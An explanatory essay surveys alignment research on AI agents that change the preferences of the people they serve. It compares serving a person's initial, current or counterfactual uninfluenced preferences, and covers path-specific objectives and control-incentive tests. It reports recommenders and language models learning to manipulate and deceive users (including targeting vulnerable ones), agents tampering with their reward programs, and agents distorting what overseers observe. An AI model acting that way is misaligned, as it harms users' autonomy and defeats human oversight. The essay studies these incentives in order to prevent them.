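# AI agents that serve the person you would have been without their influence

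## The problem: an agent that changes the person it serves

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Most of its methods treat those wants as fixed. A developer gathers evidence of what someone prefers, turns it into a score, and trains a system to score highly. But preferences change, and an AI system that advises a person every day or picks what they read can be one of the causes. In some designs, an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal) therefore tries to satisfy the preferences the person would have had without its influence. Whether that is a good idea depends on which preferences an agent should serve when a person's preferences have changed and the agent may have helped to change them.

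Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, raise the question through the case of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides her current request, but if it complies, it ignores an instruction she gave for exactly this situation. A human friend could face the same dilemma, and so far the AI has done nothing to cause it.

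In the second half of the case, suppose the developer instead trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant works as trained when it soothes her. Alice stops worrying, eats what she likes, and is truly satisfied. She even endorses what the assistant did. But the Alice who gave the first instruction might have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

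### Why changing people pays

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A reward is a number that scores one step of the system's behaviour. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. The planning horizon is the number of steps over which rewards are added up.

When an agent's reward comes from a person's reactions, a policy can earn more reward either by serving the person better or by making them easier to please. The training process can't distinguish between the two. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy than others: more content may exist for them, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more clicks than a mild interest in many. *Path-Specific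 Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that a recommender can also do well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they have.

The horizon matters because influencing a person often lowers the agent's reward now and raises it later. Soothing Alice takes time that the assistant could have spent on her meals, and a policy optimized for only the next few minutes might never do it. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent won't influence her. Clickbait is rewarded within a single step, and it takes a longer horizon to include the trust it loses.

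The 2022 recommender paper includes a simulation of the effect. The simulated users had tastes that varied along a circle, and all of them started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random around two other points, at 80 and 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement from users who drifted there. A recommender trained over a long horizon drove users strongly away from their starting tastes and concentrated them in one region. It earned 7.49 in total engagement, against 5.71 for a recommender that looked only one step ahead. When scored by the users' starting tastes, however, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the one-step recommender 1.99. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the setting so that shifting users' tastes could raise engagement, which may not be true of every real platform. But the simulation shows that ordinary training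 will lead a recommender to exploit such an opportunity where one exists.

Language models can learn to do the same. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Evidence from real users is milder. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found that users sometimes favourably rated exchanges that could weaken their judgment, such as those in which a user left a value judgment to the model and got a direct answer. A preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes favoured such answers too, but had no strong preference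 for them.

There is also less doubt now that AI can influence people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) collects several experiments. In one, writing alongside an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic facts about its audience. In a third, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that last result, which is one reason a rule against influencing anyone would be awkward to adopt.

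### A model with more than one judge

The standard mathematical model of an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function $R$ that scores every step. Using a single $R$ assumes that preferences are fixed.

To remove the assumption, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. The new ingredient, $\Theta$, is a set of states of mind the person can be in. The transition function becomes

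$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so an action $a_t$ can change the world, the person's state of mind, or both. Each state of mind $\theta$ also comes with its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Worried Alice scores the arrival of a burger one way and soothed Alice scores the same burger another way.

A "state of mind" here means anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and passing urges. The model defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would extract from them in their present condition. The definition of a state of mind is deliberately broad because current techniques cannot cleanly separate a considered preference from a craving or a mistaken belief. The model leaves open whether a person's reward function has changed when they turn down a second breakfast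 because they have just eaten the first, even though their values have hardly changed.

In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he reverts. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even when he would believe them, while believing Bob wants it always to show them, even when he wouldn't. No policy is best by both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. The choice is obvious when one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which reward function the system should follow.

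Better modelling does not remove the need to decide which of the person's states of mind should be used to judge the agent's actions. A designer could treat the state of mind as part of the state of the world and write a single reward function that depends on both. But each step begins in one state of mind and may end in another, and the person may have firm views about it from a third. The designer still has to choose which of these determines the reward. Choosing the one in which the step begins lets the current person judge, only less openly.

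The structure of the problem does not determine the answer either. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once she is up and energised she wants them, including for the times when she is tired. The states, actions, transitions and numbers are identical to those in Bob's case. Yet many people who would side with natural Bob would side with energised Diana, so no general rule that looks only at the mathematics can satisfy them in both cases. Full knowledge of every reward function would not help, because both cases already assume it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) also conclude from the model that alignment is underdetermined until someone assumes which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

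### A former person and a person who never existed

"The actual person" means the person as they are now, including any changes the agent has made in them. If the actual person's preferences are suspect because the agent influenced them, there are two obvious places to look for other preferences.

One option is for the agent to keep to the preferences the person held before it had done anything. A real person held these preferences. When Alice asked for help with her diet, she said what she wanted and could have answered questions about it.

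When we say that an agent influenced someone, we compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. This comparison needs a baseline, a default behaviour that stands in for the agent's absence. Carroll and colleagues use a policy that always does nothing. They use the term "natural reward evolution" for the probabilities of the states of mind the person would have passed through with the agent inactive. The uninfluenced person at a given time is the person as they would have been at that time under the baseline.

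The person who first instructed the agent and the person she would have become without it are easy to confuse, since both are free of the agent's influence. They differ because people change anyway. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that preferences shift with age, with hunger, and through choosing itself, since people often value an option more after they pick it. Suppose that Alice, with no assistant, would have kept to her diet for two months, dropped most of it, and taken up swimming. A year on, the uninfluenced Alice is this swimmer, who differs from both the woman who gave the first instruction and the contented woman now eating burgers. Because the swimmer never existed, nobody can observe her and she has given no instructions.

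The 2022 recommender paper considers both options as standards for judging how far a system has shifted its users. The first is each user's initial preferences, which the paper calls a "very crude" proposal. For the second, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have asked how tastes would evolve in someone who could see all the available content and had full control over their own development. No data on such people can exist, so Carroll and colleagues instead simulated a user who receives random recommendations. Even this simpler version of an uninfluenced person is predicted by a model, and it would have changed if they had chosen a baseline other than random recommendations.

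Each answer to the question of whose preferences count corresponds to an objective, a formula for the total that the agent's policy should maximise in expectation. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and three matter most here. In their formulas, $H$ is the number of steps and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the do-nothing baseline.

| Objective | Total to maximise | Whose preferences judge step $t$ |
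|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The actual person at that moment |
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | A former person: the one the agent first met |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | The uninfluenced person at that moment, who may never have existed |

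The formulas differ only in the subscript on $R$ and, in the last row, in an average. Nobody can know for certain how a person would have turned out, so the objective in that row weights each possible state of mind by its probability under the baseline. Strictly speaking, the agent therefore serves a range of possible people. The states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ in that row are real and only the judge is hypothetical, so the uninfluenced Alice judges the meals that the actual Alice eats. Farquhar and colleagues make the same substitution in their "path-specific objective", which ignores any effect an action has by changing the person's preferences. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe such an agent as optimising the feedback of a "hypothetical, uninfluenced user".

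If the system shows Bob conspiracies at all three steps, real-time reward gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he dislikes the first exposure and enjoys the next two. It gives 30 for doing nothing. Initial reward gives −300 for the conspiracies and 30 for doing nothing, because it scores every step by Bob's preferences on the first day. Natural-shifts reward gives the same two totals, because Bob's preferences would not have changed without the system's influence.

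Suppose instead that a friend would have drawn Bob into conspiracy theories after the first step, with no AI involved. Initial reward stays the same, but natural-shifts reward is now 100 for showing the conspiracies and −190 for doing nothing, because the uninfluenced Bob believes the theories in the second and third steps and wants the material. "Uninfluenced" means only that this agent has not influenced him, so the baseline still includes the influence of friends, advertisers and other AI systems.

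An agent can end up serving the person its user used to be through neglect. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of long-running personalisation, notes that people increasingly deal with the same assistant for months. Such an assistant may keep relying on a preference that its user has since replaced. Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that updates its picture of the user's values by a fraction $\lambda$ at each step. When $\lambda$ is small, the picture goes stale, and an influential assistant that acts on it pulls the user back towards their former self. By contrast, an agent that serves the uninfluenced person needs a baseline that somebody has chosen and a causal model of how the user's mind would have developed under it.

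## The case for serving the uninfluenced person

A recommender can change what its users like, and may learn to do so if that earns it reward. One way to prevent this is to build the agent so that it gains nothing by changing what people want. Another is to reward it for moving people towards good preferences and penalise it for moving them towards bad ones, but somebody would then have to specify which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the first approach because they think developers should avoid that task, since nobody can say with authority what people ought to want.

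This argument relies on the uninfluenced person as a judge only because the agent cannot raise its score by influencing her. She does not have to be wise, and her preferences do not have to be good for her. The uninfluenced Alice might even eat worse than the real one. Courts forbid the parties to pay the judge for a similar reason, although a judge they haven't paid can still be wrong.

### Delicate state

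Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle (a reward for it is hard to specify) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs might be an example.

Something can be subtle for several reasons. Its possible values may have no defensible ranking, or it may be wrong for a company to write one down. A ranking may also exist that nobody trusts the developers to describe. Sometimes a developer can specify a reward but not enforce it, because an agent that rewrites the program behind its reward can also delete the penalty for rewriting it. The law may forbid the reward. For example, a trading agent that deliberately moves a market price may be committing market manipulation. Designers also sometimes leave something unrewarded because of the role they want the agent to play, just as judges apply the law as it stands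 and ignore the political consequences. People's preferences are subtle mostly because of the problems with ranking them.

The designer divides the state of the world into a robust part, $S$, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part, $Z$, which includes users' tastes. Much of the world belongs in $S$ because it is easier to handle. For example, a video platform may know exactly how it wants to price the bandwidth that its recommendations use. Leaving $Z$ out of the reward function does not protect it, because an agent rewarded only for clicks may still get more of them by changing users' tastes.

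### A test for control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's decisions, the utility it maximises, and everything else that matters, and arrows for the possible causal effects between them. *Agent Incentives* (2021) applies the method to a recommender that picks posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

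An agent has a control incentive over a variable when controlling it would be a means to higher utility. This requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable and that the variable can affect the utility. A control incentive over $X$ is therefore possible if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through $X$, to the utility. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path, but their original opinions do not, because the choice of posts cannot change what the user thought beforehand.

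The formal definition behind the check says that there is a control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid o\,] \neq 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility and $o$ is what the agent knows when it decides. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while the real decision and its other effects stayed the same. If this substitution changes expected utility, the agent's influence on $X$ matters to its score. If $X$ has no bearing on utility, any change to it is only a side effect and there is no control incentive, even if every optimal policy changes $X$ in the same way.

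The check can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow in the diagram stands for an effect that may turn out to be zero (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

To remove the recommender's incentive, a designer has to break the path somewhere. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, see little prospect of stopping posts from affecting opinions. But the designer chooses the objective, so they propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The recommender still gains by finding posts the user likes, but not by changing what the user likes.

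The prediction model must not learn the effect it is meant to exclude. If it is trained on people who have already scrolled through a hundred posts, its estimate of the "original" user will include what those posts did to them. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on data in which each user sees only one post. They also warn that if another variable is a proxy for opinions, an incentive to control that variable can have the same result as an incentive to control opinions, even though the diagram shows no incentive to control opinions.

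### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues extend this fix to agents that act over many steps, in worlds where the robust and delicate parts affect each other. They use Judea Pearl's path-specific effect, a statistical measure of how much one thing changes another through chosen causal paths only.

The designer starts with a diagram of the whole interaction, with robust state, delicate state, action and reward at every step. From the present decision onwards, the designer deletes every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's actions or from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state have to go as well because an agent could otherwise reach a person's preferences through their surroundings, for instance by filling Alice's kitchen with crisps. The delicate states now need values from somewhere else, so the designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out the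 values, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, that they would have taken if the agent had done that. The score of a candidate action $a$ is the return it would bring with the delicate states held at those values:

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

$G'$ is the diagram without the deleted arrows, $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow at later steps, and $\epsilon$ stands for chance. The two sides may differ by the expected utility of the default action, which is the same for every candidate and so cannot affect the choice. An ordinary agent maximises the same expression with $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ replaced by $\mathbf{Z}_a$, the preferences its own action brings about.

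Suppose that Alice, when worried about her health, rates a home-cooked dinner at 5 and a burger at −5, but once soothed rates the dinner at 2 and the burger at 10. An ordinary agent can score 5 by cooking for worried Alice or 10 by soothing her and then ordering a burger, so it soothes her. Now let the default be to answer her questions and leave her worries alone, and suppose she would have stayed worried under that default. If the agent is scored by her worried ratings, the dinner still scores 5, but soothing her and ordering the burger scores −5. The agent no longer gains anything by soothing her, and the developer didn't have to decide whether she ought to worry about her health.

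The deletions happen only in the calculation. The real Alice still hears everything the assistant says, and it may still change her, but the assistant no longer gets any reward for changing her.

$\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is hard to work out. Except for effects within a single step, no experiment can measure it, because it combines the consequences of one action with the preferences that would have followed from another, and nobody ever observes both. A designer can calculate it in a simulation or estimate it with further assumptions. The estimate does not have to be accurate to remove the control incentive. As long as it does not depend, even indirectly, on what the agent does, the agent's actions cannot affect the reward through the estimated preferences. A poor estimate leads the agent to serve somebody the user would never have become, which could harm the user, but it still gives the agent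 no reason to change the user to match. This may be the design's greatest strength, since predictions about people are often wrong.

### Three ways to estimate the missing preferences

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways of filling in the delicate state $n$ steps after a decision at time $t$.

| Method | Estimate used in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A trusted default policy $\bar\pi$, and a simulation good enough to run it |
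| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | A rule $\hat p$ for how preferences drift by themselves |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of the person's preferences, and reason to expect little change |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics for when a full simulation is impractical. It is also the only one of the three based on how this particular person would have developed under a stated alternative. The state baseline instead uses a general tendency, such as people growing slightly fonder of what they already like. The fixed state assumes that the person would not have changed at all, and if the recorded preferences date from the first meeting, the agent serves the person as they were then, as it does under initial reward. How often the designer restarts the forecast from the person's actual condition also matters.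 If the designer fills in the values that the agent's own policy would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, with its control incentive.

### Trying not to influence, and not trying to

A designer worried about influence might prefer to penalize it directly. An impact penalty compares the person's actual preferences with those they would have had under some safe default, and subtracts points for the difference. It uses the same kind of causal model as the path-specific objective, and the two are easy to confuse. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried penalizing preference shifts in their 2022 recommender paper.

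They give the agent opposite reasons to act. Under a penalty, the person's actual preferences still affect the score, so the agent can raise its reward by keeping those preferences close to the predicted ones. Suppose Alice's assistant saves her an hour a day and she starts spending it at the pool. She would never have taken up swimming without the assistant, so the new interest counts as a deviation, and the assistant could reduce its penalty by booking appointments during the pool's opening hours. Ward and colleagues see this as a general fault of such penalties, which may lead a system to try to stop people from developing new interests that would change their preferences.

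Under a path-specific objective, Alice's liking for the pool doesn't affect who judges the assistant, so the assistant gains nothing by encouraging or preventing it. Ward and colleagues write that a penalty makes the agent "try not to influence" the person, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them.

They also connect the design to a definition of manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. If an agent has no incentive to change someone's preferences, then on this account any change it causes is unintended, so it isn't manipulation. Strictly, intentions and incentives are different. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases intention on the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, and a control incentive on whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. But the paper proves that the same graphical criteria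 apply to both, so a designer can check for either with one diagram.

This is a narrow sense of manipulation. A user whose interests have shrunk to a single subject may object to the change even if the system never intended it.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the early work was about agents that interfere with their own instructions. Farquhar and colleagues trace the general rule to a 2016 proposal by Taylor, in which an agent maximises a quantity while ignoring any effect that passes through a chosen channel. The agent assumes the channel is in the state that some natural decision would have left it in, then picks the decision that scores highest under that assumption. Taylor's version mostly dealt with single decisions.

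Stuart Armstrong developed a similar idea in 2017, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains it with an envelope. Suppose you tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody has written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write its own. If you instead tell it to maximise what somebody would have written had you never switched the agent on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

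"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function the agent learns depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that no policy can shift the result on average. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it favours, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

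Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process $\rho$ uninfluenceable with the help of a default policy $\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The equation takes each possible history $h_n$ of running the default policy in environment $\mu$, finds the reward function $R$ the process would have settled on at the end of it, and weights the results by how likely each history is. The right-hand side does not include the agent's actual behaviour.

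Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a small grid where an agent can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer fixes its reward function. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. The counterfactual agent goes by what the mother would have said, because its default policy is to walk straight to her. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent never asks. Its reward function stays divided between the two careers, and it takes the money, which scores 4.9 by that divided reward but −0.1 by the doctor's. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent makes a needless trip to ask the mother and scores 9.5, while the counterfactual agent goes directly to the money and scores 9.9. The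 researchers counted the mother's answer as correct, which favoured the counterfactual agent. Even so, it is striking that the ordinary agent avoids asking when it can predict an unwelcome answer.

Everitt and colleagues applied the construction to reward functions that a user keeps updating. Their agent pursues the reward function it would have had under a fixed safe policy that exerts minimal influence on the user's updates. They suggest that this function may be a good guide to what "a non-manipulated user wants". In their example, a faulty program rewards an agent for collecting rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the program to reward diamonds. An ordinary agent changes the program itself so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds. The counterfactual agent predicts the correction the user would have made and collects diamonds.

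The agent still has one incentive, to learn more about what the user would have wanted. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could extend to forceful interrogation. They also note that the agent may ignore a correction the user actually makes if the user would not have made it under the safe policy, a drawback directly relevant to Alice.

In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, these proposals are path-specific objectives that differ in their delicate state and baseline. The click model trained on original opinions uses a fixed-state baseline, with the user's opinions as the delicate state. Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual agent uses a policy baseline, and its delicate state is its own reward function.

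### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a study of systems that change the population they serve through their predictions or behaviour. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and the researchers ran it with 20 environments and a population of small neural networks as recommenders. At each step, it draws some users, with the more loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender picks an article type for each user and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Clicks make users more loyal. By assumption, users also grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them.

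Each recommender improves its predictions by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection rewards whatever led to a high score, including making users more predictable. Without intervention, the system gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable still.

Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a platform may try to earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. They then changed the score that decides which recommenders survive. One version calculated the score as if users still had their starting preferences. Another used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite article type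 grew slightly at every step.

All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts over 2,000 steps, averaged across 100 random seeds. The random-policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty kept changing at about the same rate as before, as intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had proposed a different remedy for the same simulation, which was to move recommenders between environments so that none could benefit from the users it had changed. In the 2022 runs, this seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

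The result supports the central claim that a designer can remove the reward for changing users' tastes and still have a recommender that works. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had written the rule by which preferences changed and could therefore calculate what users would have been like under random recommendations. A real platform would have to infer this from data about people whose preferences it can't observe directly. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method because they had no measure of good preferences, so they also could not report whether the users ended up better off.

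### The drift that remained

Preferences still moved under all three versions, and some drift appeared even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation any exposure increases interest, so an accurate recommender narrows people's tastes just by showing them the same subjects again and again.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing the control incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a system that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. If people's preferences are like the box, the main danger is an agent that searches for the right places to press, and a path-specific objective removes the reason to search.

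Political beliefs might be like this, since people already live among influences that pull in many directions. But if the material that most interests someone with a certain outlook is also the most likely to radicalise them, a recommender that only tries to interest the person they would have been will still radicalise them. Ward and colleagues likewise concede that path-specific objectives do nothing about echo chambers and filter bubbles, and that adding an impact penalty to address them would bring back some of the bad incentives. Nobody has a general way to show that a system is stable, although one bad case is enough to show that it isn't.

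The condition weakens the case most for recommenders, where it is hardest to accept because ordinary good service can do the damage. Recommenders are also the example this literature uses most. The condition is easiest to accept where harm would take skill and persistence, as in talking someone out of a firm conviction.

### Later tests and uses

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a signaller who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. The signaller profits most by always defending, which deceives the opponent whenever the signaller is weak. When the researchers removed the signaller's influence on the opponent during training, the signaller learned to retreat when weak. In the other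 game, the signaller knows a number that its partner has to bet on and scores only through the partner's bet. With its influence on the partner removed, every policy scored the same, so the signaller learned nothing. A different method, which checks each policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones, found the best honest policy in both games. Both games last a single step and the other player's policy never changes, so the results are little evidence about long relationships. They do show that path-specific objectives suit an agent that can be useful in some way other than through the state it must not aim at. A recommender can do this by matching articles to existing tastes, but the signaller in the second game can score only by influencing its partner.

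More recent work applies the same incentive analysis to language models. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, and ignores what actually happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive over later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. In three test settings, two of them with language models, agents with ordinary training learned multi-step tricks to earn undeserved reward, and MONA prevented this. A MONA assistant would gain nothing by soothing Alice today to earn reward from her satisfaction next month. It could still gain by flattering her in the current message or by misleading the overseer. The method limits how far ahead the agent's reward extends but, unlike a path-specific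 objective, does not put any part of the world off limits.

Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is not bad in itself and that designers cannot avoid it. They would have a system pursue a person's estimated well-being within limits, including limits on how far it may shift the person's preferences or beliefs. This would regulate the agent's influence rather than remove its incentive to exert it.

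*The Veto Variable* (2026) finds a gap in the basic test for control incentives. An agent can make a human overseer less likely to overrule it by behaving well and letting the overseer see this, or by distorting what the overseer sees. Both routes pass through the overseer's observations, so the test detects an incentive in either case and doesn't distinguish earned trust from capture of the overseer. A path-specific version of the test separates the two by removing the route through the agent's honest conduct and checking whether the agent would still gain by affecting what the overseer observes. The same problem arises in a diagram with a single node for a person's preferences, because good advice and manipulation both pass through that node.

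## The case for serving the person as they now are

An agent with a path-specific objective serves a hypothetical Alice whom it never influenced, but the actual Alice eats the meals and lives with their effects. If the two disagree about dinner, the agent cooks what the uninfluenced Alice would have liked and treats the actual Alice's complaints only as evidence of what the uninfluenced Alice would have said. But most people expect an assistant to notice when they are miserable and to stop when they tell it to.

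### Derek and Charlie

Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He has never acted on this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

Natural-shifts reward evaluates Derek's life by the standards of the Derek the assistant never influenced. That Derek never becomes a poet, so he never finds out that he dislikes it, and he keeps his ambition indefinitely. The best policy by his standards is therefore to push the actual Derek into poetry and keep him there. The actual Derek rates every step of this life at −10, but his rating does not enter the total, so the policy would be the same if he rated it at −10,000.

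The agent has no control incentive here. It would score just as well if Derek turned out to love poetry, so his change of heart is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues use a broader test for this reason. Under their test, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction, whether or not the agent gains from the difference. Natural-shifts reward fails this test in Derek's case. Farquhar and colleagues would say instead that Derek's preferences are not stable and that they claim safety for their method only where preferences are, but Derek is just as unhappy under either description.

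Carroll and colleagues admit that Charlie's case is less plausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, a situation he rates at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can raise his target to three or four units by making him anxious about dehydration. If his target becomes three, he will drink two, the amount he originally wanted. This result scores 0 by his earlier standard but −5 by his present one. Missing his target by one unit lowers the score by 1, as before, so the anxiety must account for the other 4.

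An agent that maximises natural-shifts reward makes Charlie anxious, because without the assistant he would have gone on wanting two units. Carroll and colleagues find this outcome hard to assess, and some people might accept a little worry for the sake of their health, but the worry should still count. Natural-shifts reward replaces the person's whole state of mind, including emotions, with a predicted one. Charlie's day is therefore scored as if he were calm, and his actual anxiety is ignored. A designer could make anxiety count by treating it as part of the robust state, but this would give the agent an incentive to manage people's anxiety, the same incentive that led Alice's assistant to soothe her.

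Real-time reward, under which the actual person judges each step, does better in both cases. It leaves Derek with an unfulfilled ambition, and it leaves Charlie one unit short, at −1 a day instead of −5.

### Past desires and changing selves

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from a gentler one in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He no longer has the desire, though he thinks no less of poetry. If people ought to fulfil the desires of their whole lives, whenever they have them, then his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems. Parfit expects most readers to find this hard to believe.

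Some past desires raise no difficulty because they were conditional on still being felt. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. Much of what people ask of an assistant is probably like this. A craving for curry last week is no reason to order curry tonight. Other desires are not conditional. Parfit imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and made regular payments to a fund for it. Then a new passion makes him lose interest. His old desires could outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. If past, present and future desires all had equal weight, it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he has no wish to continue and never will.

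People also lose desires because they change their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks they can usually ignore these past desires, since they depended on judgments the person now rejects. He treats predicted values the same way. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a young man who loves risk and strong emotions expects to care about security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to values he now finds worthless.

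If a desire that somebody held for fifty years has such a weak claim, a desire they never held seems to have an even weaker one. Parfit does make an exception for changes of mind that we regard as corruption, and manipulation is an obvious candidate. But the exception depends on the person recognising the corruption. Parfit notes that someone who thinks their ideals have decayed still believes in the old ones, even if they care about them less, whereas soothed Alice doesn't think that anything in her has decayed.

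Parfit is also asking what a person has reason to do. On the separate question of what others should do for that person, he distinguishes the person's interests from their autonomy. He would give no extra weight to someone's present desires in working out what would be best for them, but overriding those desires may still be wrong because it would infringe their autonomy. The case for obeying the actual Alice therefore rests mostly on autonomy and doesn't require believing that burgers are good for her.

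Krister Bykvist's argument in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) applies more directly to people who never existed. He considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and will prefer being married if they stay single. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. This would disqualify the uninfluenced Derek's enthusiasm for the poet's life, because he never led it.

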